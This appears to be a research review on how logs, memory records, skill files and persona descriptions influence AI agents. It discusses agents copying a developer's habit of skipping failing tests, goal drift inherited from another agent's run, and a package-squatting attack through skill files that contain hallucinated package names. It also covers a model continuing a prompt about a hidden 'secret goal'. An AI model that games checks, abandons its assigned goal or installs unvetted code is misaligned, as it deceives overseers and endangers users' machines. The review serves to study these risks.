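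In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled the top heads of each kind and tested the models on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Disabling the function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads had about the same effect as disabling random heads. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement with the 2022 work to its measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They also found that many induction heads turn into function-vector heads during training.

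If that holds for larger models, the log could influence an agent even when its wording doesn't match the agent's own situation. The agent could represent what the developer did as a task, roughly "make the failing check stop counting", and apply it to a check with a different name. But the tasks in these experiments were as simple as forming a plural or naming a capital city, so applying the result to hours of debugging is a large extrapolation.

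### Examples as evidence about the author

A different explanation starts from the training data, which many kinds of people wrote. Predicting the next word is easier if you can tell who is writing. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model can infer properties of the person or agent likely to have produced the context, and that these influence what it writes next. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposed that models infer which group of authors is writing, such as truthful or untruthful ones, and continue in that group's manner. On this account, the agent would mainly infer from the log that the text it is continuing comes from somebody careless, rather than learn about skip markers.

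In 2021, Xie and colleagues described in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The model learns a starting probability for each hypothesis in training, and the context updates it. In an invented example, the odds that the author is careless start at 1 to 99. A careless author is three times as likely as a careful one to produce each transcript of careless work, so each transcript multiplies the odds by three. After four transcripts the odds are 81 to 99, a probability of 45%. After five they are 243 to 99, or 71%. The first transcript raises the probability by only two points and the fifth raises it by 26, although they are equally strong evidence.

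Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this kind of account on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked whether the model would say various statements typical of a certain character, and put up to 128 answered questions in the context, all answered as that character would. The share of in-character answers followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. But the evidence accumulated more slowly than simple multiplication implies. In their formula, the logarithm of the odds after N examples is

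log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting value, γ sets the strength of an example and α is a discount for repetition. With α at zero, this is the calculation above. The table repeats the illustration with α set to 0.5, which is also an invented value.

| Careless transcripts read | Probability of a careless author, no discount | With the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
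| 3 | 21% | 6% |
| 4 | 45% | 8% |
| 5 | 71% | 11% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 25% |
| 18 | over 99.9% | 52% |

The tipping point moves from the fifth transcript to the eighteenth. An agent that reads five pages per search may therefore stay well short of it, unless it starts out much more likely to behave carelessly or the pages are unusually strong evidence. Bigelow and colleagues' fitted formula had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out averages, but this result covers only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and choices between two kinds of behaviour.

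Real models also break the rules of Bayesian inference. Suppose a Bayesian reasoner generates further examples from its own predictions and updates on them. If the order of the examples carries no information, its prediction should stay the same on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that models violate this property and concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis is false. Awada (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reached a milder conclusion. Reordering the same examples shifts a model's individual predictions, which would not happen under Bayesian inference, but the predictions are still closer to the Bayesian answer than to one based only on the frequencies in the examples. This suggests that the ranking of search results, as well as their content, could matter for an agent that searches the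 web.

Another weakness of the illustration is that it multiplies the evidence as though the transcripts were independent, when several could be reposts of one developer's log. More importantly, evidence about whoever wrote the page need not be evidence about the agent reading it. Training data contains many documents that quote someone at length and then continue in a different voice, so a model has had practice telling the two voices apart.

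### Agents that read records of earlier work

Many agents keep a memory of past tasks, retrieve those most similar to the current task and use them as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to query health records, one planned a car's path, and one classified network attacks. The table shows their success rates, in per cent, under four rules for what to store.

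| What enters the memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that pass a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call "experience-following". The correlation alone proves little, because similar tasks tend to have similar right answers. In a second, more convincing experiment with the driving agent, they kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own stored answers with the correct ones, and the agent immediately performed better. When the memory stored everything, the performance gap widened as the agent kept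 adding its own mistakes. This comes close to measuring the transmission effect, because the topic of the examples stays fixed and only the behaviour in them changes.

However, some records led to quite different outputs even when the tasks closely matched. Deleting records with a history of poor results raised the health agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%.

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show that copying can help an agent. Their agent kept records only of tasks it had completed successfully, and retrieved relevant parts of them at each step of a new task. Success rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, and from 75% to 79% on a database benchmark. The gain on ALFWorld was larger than the gain from upgrading GPT-4o-mini to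 GPT-4o.

However, some of their successful records led to failures when the agent reused them, because the original run had succeeded despite bad decisions. The developer's log is such a record, and a filter that keeps successes would keep it because the build passed. Results also varied noticeably between five runs of the same procedure on the database benchmark. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute this partly to early examples, which steer the agent towards particular strategies and so shape the examples it stores later.

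Agents can also store lessons drawn from the records, such as rules, summaries or skill files (guides that agents load when needed). In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared these lessons with raw records across three models and three benchmarks. Agents with raw records did better than agents without memory in all nine combinations. On ALFWorld, for example, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 84.4% of the time with records and 70.4% without memory. Raw records also did better than stored lessons in seven of the nine combinations. Agents given both did worse than agents given only records in seven. Llama-4-Scout's success rate on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, fell from 20.0% with records alone to 7.2% with both.

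Wang and colleagues suggest that a faulty rule can return after deletion. An agent follows the rule, the memory stores a record of what it did, and a later summary of that record produces the same rule again. They found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this, but the same associations would appear if the model simply tended to repeat the same mistake.

### Taking over another agent's work

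In all of these experiments, the agent's designers meant it to imitate the examples. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where imitation was wrong. The agents managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging them to favour companies with low emissions. The researchers scored drift from 0, when all the money was in stocks that served the goal, to 1, when none was.

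Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while every newer model showed little or no drift. The researchers then gave the newer models one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted runs as the earlier part of their own task and had them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason at length before acting, usually identified the right goal but often failed to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

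In a harder version, the agent had a legitimate first period of investing for low emissions and was then supposed to switch to investing for profit. When GPT-4o-mini had handled a 32-step first period and the next ten steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift.

Some of this drift is not copying. In the harder version, most of the models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green ones they had inherited. This counts as drift on the researchers' measure because the system prompt required them to use the whole budget. But these models had stopped imitating GPT-4o-mini and were failing to undo its earlier choices, like the flagship models in the takeover tests by Wu and colleagues. The clearest copying comes from Qwen3 and the standard Gemini, which kept adding to the drift. GPT-5-mini drifted after the takeover when the prompt didn't explicitly specify that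 the budget included the stocks already held, and clearer instructions helped.

The task mattered too. Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in which the agent set the order of patients in an emergency room and was told to put insured patients first. Most models recovered on this task, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over under pressure. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than running a portfolio. A model's own preferences might also play a part.

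A model's tendency to obey its system prompt over a user's message did not reliably predict how easily an inherited record could mislead it. Qwen3-235B obeyed its system prompt better than any other model outside OpenAI's GPT-5 family, yet it was among the easiest to mislead. The thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern.

These results probably overstate the danger from web pages. The earlier steps appeared in the model's context as its own work, whereas a retrieved page arrives as the output of a tool. The pressure from stakeholders also continued after the takeover, and a web page about test timeouts brings no such pressure. But the memory experiments show that an agent can also follow records presented as past examples when its set-up encourages this. A developer's log found by search has less influence than either the model's apparent own work or those records,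 though how much less is an open question.

### What strong models ignore and what they copy

The evidence that strong models treat a transcript as data, which they can use or ignore, comes largely from mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave open models worked solutions before asking them new questions. The examples appeared to help, mostly because the scoring script took the last number in an output as the answer, while models without examples put their answers in a box. The examples had taught the models where to write the answer, and most of the advantage vanished after the researchers fixed the script.

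The content of the examples made little difference to the stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B did about as well with half of each worked solution replaced by "XXX" as it did with the full solutions. Older and weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B did get better at the mathematics itself from the examples. An example's format thus seems to transfer easily even when its reasoning does not. Effort may also transfer, since one 8-billion-parameter model seemed to pick up oversimplified reasoning from simple examples.

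In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five open models trained to reason at length, with up to 32 billion parameters. When given retrieved solutions, detailed and of high quality, to the problems most similar to each test question, all five did worse than with no examples. One example lowered accuracy on a mathematics contest by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On a set of hard science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

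They blame two failures. When a question closely resembles the example, the model treats it as the same problem and copies intermediate steps nearly word for word. It also fails to extract the strategy that would have helped. In one of their cases, the example and the question both involve the digits 1 to 8, and the model applies the example's idea of two groups that each sum to about 18 to a question about divisibility by 22. This case is an awkward illustration because the two sets of alternating digits do have to sum to 18 each, so the model copied a correct step without having a reason for it. The drops in accuracy are better evidence that copying often goes wrong.

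Removing the example before the model wrote its final answer recovered some of the loss. Having the model first compare the two problems, then work from the lessons without seeing the example's solution, worked better and raised GPT-4.1's score on the contest from 34% to 48%. So an example that hurts when the model imitates it can help when the model analyses it.

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that even correct examples can substantially lower accuracy, especially for smaller models and harder tasks. They altered the questions in a set of examples and gave each new question its correct answer.

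This evidence doesn't settle what a strong model would do with the developer's log. A model that already knows how to solve an equation has little to gain from somebody else's solution, and the equation has one right answer. Whether to spend another hour investigating a timeout or skip it is a matter of judgement, and either choice can end in a successful build, so an example has more room to influence the decision. The resistance that Cheng and colleagues found in mathematics may therefore not predict how models act in cases like this.

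### Similar tasks and unrelated ones

In these studies, copying increases as the demonstration becomes more similar to the task at hand. Search engines tend to return similar demonstrations because an agent writes its query from its own error message. The pages it gets back come disproportionately from people who had the same error, so the log it retrieves is probably among those on the web that it is most likely to copy.

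It is much less clear whether the habit would carry over to a task the log was not about, such as the customer import with 40 rejected rows. Explanations of in-context learning differ on this. Induction heads in their literal form would carry the habit over only where the wording recurs. A function vector would carry it over to tasks that the model represents as the same kind. If the model infers from the log that it is continuing a careless author's work, the carelessness should appear everywhere, including in the import.

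The trajectory studies can't distinguish between these, because they all tested agents on the same kind of work the records showed. The closest evidence comes from training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models (trained them further) on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. Earlier work found that such training makes models behave badly on unrelated questions too. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The further a question was from them, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set.

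The form of the examples mattered as well as their subject. Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content, reduced the rate of bad behaviour by 52.5% on average. If reading works like training in this respect, and it may not, a habit would spread mainly to tasks that resemble the demonstration, and a raw terminal log would influence a coding agent more than the same story told in a blog post. When Li and colleagues instead told a model in its prompt to play an evil character, its bad behaviour did not depend on how close a question was to any training set.

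## How-to guides and skill files: following published procedures

An agent that reads a work log still has to decide whether to do what the developer did. A how-to guide leaves less to decide, because its author wrote it for readers to follow. Agents do follow guides, and a good one helps them finish tasks they would otherwise fail, while a bad one has the opposite effect. Researchers have mostly counted finished tasks, which is good evidence that a procedure changed what the agent did but doesn't show much about whether the agent picked up a habit.

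### How a procedure reaches an agent

An agent may find a procedure by searching. The page it retrieves is written for people and includes the site's menus, the author's asides and perhaps two alternative methods, so the agent has to pick out the steps that fit its own situation.

A software project can also keep an instruction file in its main folder, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file usually lists the commands for building and testing the code, along with the project's rules. Many coding agents load it into context at the start of every session, whether or not the task calls for it. The agent has some reason to give it more weight than a web page, since the project's owners presumably chose its contents.

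A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts and reference documents. At the start, the harness (the program that runs the model in a loop) puts only each skill's name and one-line description into the context. The model opens the instructions if it judges from the description that the skill is relevant, so an agent can have a hundred skills available and read only a few of them.

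Here is an invented skill for the failing build:

> Name: fix-test-timeouts
>
> Description: Use when integration tests time out.
>
> Rerun the failing tests once. Look in the database log for slow queries. The test server needs 40 seconds to start after an upgrade, so set TEST_DB_WAIT to 60. Never skip the ledger tests, which once caught a double charge. Run the whole suite before you finish.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how much skills help, reports 2,014,000 public skills, up from about 37,000 in the researchers' January 2026 count. The larger figure may include some skills more than once, because the researchers removed duplicates only within each source. Most skills are short, with a median instruction file of about 1,200 tokens, and about 60% of the skills that the researchers could download contain only an instruction file.

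### Selecting, judging, executing and checking

To benefit from a skill, an agent has to select it, judge whether it applies, carry out its steps and check the result. It can fail at any of these.

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents select skills by giving them SkillsBench tasks and a pool of 5 to 100 skills that always included the right ones. Of the skills the agents used, 29.6% were right for the task when the pool held 5 skills and 3.3% when it held 100, because the agents opened many irrelevant files. They chose better when asked only to name the useful skills, without doing the task, getting 70.0% right with 5 skills and 63.7% with 100. In these naming tests, skills on similar subjects confused the agents more than a larger pool did.

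Oddly, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on the tasks hardly changed, at 36.4% with the smallest pool and 39.3% with the largest. Jiang and colleagues conclude that an agent can succeed without using the exact skill, since a related one may help too. It is also possible that the skills weren't helping much in this experiment. In the SkillsBench researchers' own tests, the same model in the same harness passed 36.0% of tasks with no skills and 60.8% with the right ones. The comparison is rough because the two teams ran the benchmark differently.

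Jiang and colleagues compared 528 sets of three runs on the same task. In each set, one run had no help, one had cleaned-up records of earlier runs, and one had a skill that a model had distilled from those records. Another model then classified how each run went. In 10.0% of the runs with a skill, the agent ignored the guidance or misapplied it, for instance by mechanically following steps that no longer applied. In the build example, an agent would make this mistake if it set TEST_DB_WAIT to 60 when the timeouts came from a query that never returns.

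Skills helped most with execution. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, and outputs in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Skills hardly improved how agents checked their work. In 12.5% of runs without a skill and 11.7% of runs with one, the main fault was that the agent reviewed its work without running it. An agent that does this is unlikely to notice that the procedure it followed was wrong.

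The classifying model also labeled how each skill had its effect. The skill gave the agent a usable sequence of steps, a checklist or a plan for testing in 65.7% of cases, and supplied knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5%. If this is right, skills mostly change what an agent does rather than what it knows. But these skills came from the agents' own earlier runs, so they probably contained little a model didn't already know, and expert files may well be different.

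### Public guides, raw and distilled

Most how-to text on the web is written for human readers. In *MMG2Skill*, Che, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can use it. They collected product documentation, wiki pages and beginners' strategy articles for 130 tasks in desktop software, Minecraft, and the games Doudizhu and Mahjong. Six models that can process both images and text attempted the tasks.

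In the full system, a model first turns the guides into skill files and attempts the task. Without seeing the score, it then examines a record of the attempt, revises the skill files and tries again, up to five times in all. It stops early if it judges that it has succeeded.

The full system beat the same model without a guide in all 18 combinations of model and domain, by 2.5 to 33.3 points. Pasting the raw guides into the context raised the score in only 7 of the 18 combinations, lowered it in 9 and left it unchanged in 2. The table gives average scores out of 100.

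| Domain | No guide | Raw guide | Skill from the guide, first attempt | Skill after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop software | 42.7 | 42.8 | 51.1 | 55.7 |
| Minecraft | 43.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 66.1 |
| Doudizhu and Mahjong | 46.7 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 61.7 |

Che and colleagues blame the mismatch between guides and the agent's actual situation. A guide may include neighbouring procedures, assume a certain starting point, or give advice that no longer fits once the agent has gone off course. For desktop software, most of the gain came from turning the guide into a skill, since written instructions translate easily into commands. In Minecraft, the first version of the skill made no difference on average, and the entire gain came from revising it.

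In one Minecraft task, agents start with bamboo and have to make sticks. Agents without a guide tried the usual recipe, which needs wooden planks, and used up their steps looking for wood. Agents with a skill distilled from the guides made the sticks from bamboo. The guides' content changed what the agents did, although the single fact that sticks can be made from bamboo would probably have been enough.

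The 18 wins are weaker evidence about public guides than they look, because the system could try each task up to five times and revised its skill on the same task that was scored. Retries alone don't seem to explain the gain, though. When the researchers gave two of the models the raw guide, with notes on earlier failures added to the context and the same five attempts, the models did worse than with revised skills on both desktop software and Minecraft.

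### Skill files that experts wrote

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science and finance to office work. Each comes with expert skill files and an automatic test of the finished work. Li and colleagues ran every task with and without the skills, three times each, in 18 combinations of model and harness. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. On one task, about replaying a cache for a language model, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, probably because models have already been trained on a lot of text about writing software.

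These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they picked skills from the top quarter of their own quality ranking. They also had no control file of similar length, and they acknowledge that some of the gain could come from having more text in the context.

Even so, the skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. The experts' methods were sound in principle, but some were needlessly heavy, some displaced a better approach that the agent would have used by default, and some pointed it to a solver program that it couldn't debug. Li and colleagues attribute all of these failures to skills that give a single "correct" method without stating when a lighter one would do. Very long, comprehensive files added only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for skills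 of standard length.

Whether an agent has a written procedure seems to matter much more than how the procedure is worded. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) rewrote the skills for 30 SkillsBench tasks in four ways, keeping the content as constant as they could. One version gave general principles, two gave step-by-step guidance (one of them with a worked example), and one gave a detailed checklist. The original skills and all four rewrites raised pass rates by 18 to 36 points over having no skill. GPT-5.5 did 0.7 points better with checklists than with principles, and DeepSeek V4-Flash did 6.7 points worse, but neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Adding the worked example raised the pass rate by 0.7 points for one model and 1.3 for the other. With 30 tasks, the study could reliably detect only differences of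 about 8 to 16 points or more, so small effects of wording remain possible.

### Skill files that models wrote

Li and colleagues also had three models write the skills, each running in its own company's harness. For each task, a first session received the task and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and was told to write skill files without solving the task. A fresh session that could not see the first one's reasoning then attempted the task with only those files. All three models did worse than they had with no skill.

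| Model and harness | Pass rate with no skill | Change with the model's own skills | Change with expert skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the drop of 8 to 11.5 points. In some runs, the second session never found the files. In others, the writing stage took the place of work on the task. In still others, the agent used files whose content was confidently wrong. Only the last reason involves an agent following a bad procedure, so wrong instructions account for just part of the drop.

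Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, got a more encouraging result. They gave 13 models 382 workplace tasks covering 22 skills. Each skill came in two versions, a handcrafted one they had adapted from public skills and a generated one drafted by a leading model. Of the 13 models, 12 passed every test on a larger share of tasks with the generated version than with the handcrafted one.

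The studies' different designs explain much of this. In SkillsBench, agents worked through many steps on a computer and had to find the files themselves. Belikova and colleagues called the model once per task, without tools, and put the assigned skill directly in its prompt. The model couldn't overlook the file, and writing it didn't take effort away from the task.

The generated files were also broader. The handcrafted database skill only covers turning an unfamiliar SQLite database into structured data, while the generated one is a seven-section reference on writing and speeding up queries. When tasks vary, a broad reference is more likely to contain something useful, and a model that has the whole file in its prompt doesn't have to search for it.

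The handcrafted skills were also a weak baseline. Averaged over the 13 models, they raised the share of fully passed tasks by less than 0.1 percentage points over having no skill, while the generated skills raised it by 2.7. For GPT-5.4, the generated skills raised full passes from 47.6% to 50.1% but lowered the average share of tests passed from 81.6% to 77.5%. The study found no gain like that from the expert files in SkillsBench. The generated skills may also have had an advantage because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the first drafts of 288 of the 382 tasks, and a model-written reference might match a model's idea of what such tasks involve.

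### Skills distilled from good and bad runs

A separate experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to showing that agents follow bad procedures. They collected successful and failed runs of each task, had a model write a skill from five of the runs, and tested agents with that skill on the same task. Terminal-Bench 2 and Terminal-Bench-Pro are sets of command-line tasks. The figures are success rates in per cent.

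| Agent and benchmark | No skill | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4 | 75.5 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8 | 72.5 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9 | 74.5 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SkillsBench | 47.6 | 74.3 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

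Agents did better with skills from successes than with no skill in all six rows, and worse with skills from failures in all six. The two kinds of skill cover the same task in the same format, so they are rough controls for each other, and the gap between them must come largely from their content. The lack of a working solution can't explain why agents do worse with skills from failures than with no skill, because agents with no skill lack one too. Some of the drop might come from the distraction of an extra file.

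The model that wrote the skills knew which runs had failed, and could have turned the failures into warnings. With a skill written from three successes and two failures, Gemini succeeded on 74.6% of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. When the researchers didn't tell the writing model which runs had failed, Gemini's success rate fell to 40.0%, which is lower than with no skill. Published procedures seldom come with a reliable record of whether they worked, so an agent that distils skills from web pages is closer to the second situation.

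### Thirty rewrites without feedback

Skills go out of date, and people increasingly have models maintain them. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model repeatedly rewrites an expert's skill without testing it. They gave each of six models a skill, a one-sentence topic and an instruction to identify problems and improve the text. Each model then revised its own output in the same way, for thirty rounds. Agents built on the same model attempted tasks with the result, so the rewriting could adapt the skill to the model that would use it.

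On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite of the skill files, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. All six models did worse. On a set of logic questions, thirty rewrites lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as without a skill file. On medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% that the models reached without a skill file.

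To find out what had disappeared, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from the topic alone. They also split each expert skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and code blocks, and had a model judge how many of the ten model-written skills contained each item. An item that appears in none of them is one the model would rarely write unprompted. After thirty rewrites, 23.1% of those items survived, compared with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten. The gap was about the same size when a second model repeated the judgements on a sample of 20 tasks.

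A rewrite of the invented build skill would probably keep the advice to rerun the tests and look in the log, since any model would write it, but drop the value for TEST_DB_WAIT and the rule about the ledger tests. Without the value, the agent would lose some time. The rule is the only line that forbids a shortcut, so without it an agent might skip tests that the original skill would have protected. This is a guess based on Guo and colleagues' general result, since they didn't report separately on cautions of this kind.

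They then put lost items back into the thirtieth version. The table shows average pass rates in per cent.

| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | Logic questions | Medical calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| With lost items restored that the model sometimes writes itself | 30.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| With lost items restored that the model never wrote itself | 34.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
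| With all lost items restored | 35.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the items that the model never wrote itself recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, and restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4. Restoring both groups together recovered 10.2 points, less than the sum of 13.2, so the two groups partly substitute for each other. The remaining 4 or so points may have been lost because of what the rewriting added or rearranged. This is strong evidence that the content of a skill changes what agents achieve, because the topic stayed fixed and only some of the items differed.

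It also seems to conflict with the finding that skills supply missing knowledge in only 4.5% of cases. The difference may come partly from who wrote the skills. Jiang and colleagues tested skills that a model had distilled from the agents' own earlier runs, whereas Guo and colleagues started from expert files. A model may also know a step but leave it out unless prompted, so an item it doesn't write unprompted isn't necessarily missing knowledge.

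Guo and colleagues used this by marking the items the model never wrote itself with a bold tag and adding an instruction for the agent to include them in its plan as written. Although the skill's wording stayed the same, the average pass rate on SkillsBench rose by 4.8 points, with gains of 1.1 to 12.6 points for individual models. So agents had been skipping some of the expert's instructions even with the full text available.

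Rewriting can help when it draws on evidence from runs. Belikova and colleagues had a model revise their handcrafted skills once, using records of how agents had performed with them. The share of fully passed tasks rose by 3.7 to 6.7 points for three Qwen models. The revising model had information about what went wrong, which the models in the thirty-round study never received.

### Skill files as public text

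Once an author publishes a skill, other people's agents can load it, and other authors can copy it into their own skills. Li and colleagues scored skills on completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. Public skills in general averaged 6.2 out of 12, while the skills in their benchmark averaged 10.1. None of the four criteria measures whether a procedure works or is safe to run, and the skipping guide would score fairly well on clarity and specificity.

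An error in a skill can therefore spread widely before anybody notices it. Suppose a model drafts a skill and invents the name of a software package in an installation command. Agents that run the command get an error message and work around it, and authors who copy the skill never run it. If a stranger then registers the missing name and uploads code under it, the command installs that code on every machine where an agent follows the skill. The stranger doesn't have to alter the skill file, and an agent that reads it sees an ordinary installation step.

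Some systems create skills without a human author. SkillClaw, which Belikova and colleagues describe briefly, turns records of many users' agents into a shared repository of skills, so one agent's workaround can become another agent's instructions. The results on good and bad runs suggest that the quality of these repositories depends heavily on whether someone records which runs succeeded. According to Guo and colleagues, another system, Hermes Agent, by default edits its skills without testing them.

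Project instruction files are less well understood. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which random rule files helped coding agents about as much as carefully chosen ones. If that result holds up, part of the benefit comes from having a file at all, and the particular rules matter less than the people who write them think. Comparing agents with and without an instruction file would then give little evidence of whether agents follow the rules.

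### Beyond the task that the file was about

In these experiments, agents worked on the kind of task their skill or guide covered. None of the researchers left a skill in the context and then gave the agent an unrelated job, so none measured carry-over. The closest result comes from Belikova and colleagues, who developed one skill for handling PDF files on project managers' tasks and another on data scientists' tasks. Each skill improved results in its own role, by 11.7 and 6.2 points respectively, and lowered them in the other role, by between 4.8 and 7.5 points. The agents evidently kept following a procedure where it didn't fit. But the researchers had assigned them the skill for that task, so this shows an agent's poor judgement about a skill file it had been given, not a new tendency.

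Pass rates can also miss changes in how agents behave. Suppose two skills for downloading data are identical except that one includes a step to switch off a security check. Agents would finish the download equally often with either, and a benchmark that tests only the downloaded file would score them the same. Researchers would have to check the record of each run for the unsafe step. They could then test whether the behavior carries over to an unrelated job that involves another security check.

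A skill is likely to affect unrelated tasks less than a developer's log does, because it usually comes with a description of when to use it, such as "Use when integration tests time out". An agent that follows this description has no reason to apply the steps to a customer import. A log has no such limit, and the model may also treat it as evidence about the kind of author whose text it is continuing.

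General principles might apply to more tasks than step-by-step instructions do. A skill could contain the advice "a blocked build is worse than a missed bug", which fits the import with its 40 rejected rows as well as the tests. The skills that Xu and Wu rewrote as principles worked about as well as their checklists, so agents can evidently act on general advice. Principles therefore seem worth testing for carry-over to other tasks, but Xu and Wu tried them only on the tasks that the original skills were for.

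## Persona descriptions: text that tells a model who it is

The release engineer description from the build example gives no advice about tests, so it affects what the model does only if the model begins to act as that character would. Research on the characters that models play explains how this could happen, though most of that research concerns descriptions in system prompts and training data, not on web pages.

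### Many characters and one default

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text in which all kinds of people and characters speak, so it has to represent to some extent what each of them wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continues the story with David writing a lukewarm reference, which makes sense only given his motives. The paper calls the characters that a model can simulate "personas", and these include real people, fictional characters and AI systems.

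In the next stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives helpful and honest replies in dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, this refines one persona and makes it the default, though the right context can still bring out others. They credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also treats the assistant as a privileged persona, but uses the word "persona" only for a stable profile that can be recognised again, which excludes many of the roles a model can play.

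In persona induction, text in the context changes which character the model plays. The change can bring in material that the text doesn't contain. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclip production is a stock goal of dangerous machines in stories about AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. A persona description on a web page could work the same way, which would make its effect hard to predict from reading the page.

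All three wrote for Anthropic, and they say they are unsure how complete the account is. They attribute errors such as miscounting the letters in a word to the model's limited ability to portray the Assistant. This explanation may be right, but it makes the account harder to refute.

### Measuring a persona inside the model

Researchers call the vectors that a model computes at each layer its activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found directions among the activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is the difference between two averages:

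persona vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Researchers can monitor a trait by measuring how far the model's activations lie along its vector. They can also strengthen or weaken the trait by adding or subtracting a multiple of the vector, which is called steering. Marks and colleagues report that system prompts and examples in the context shift the model along the same directions that training does. A developer's log and a persona description may therefore act partly through the same internal change.

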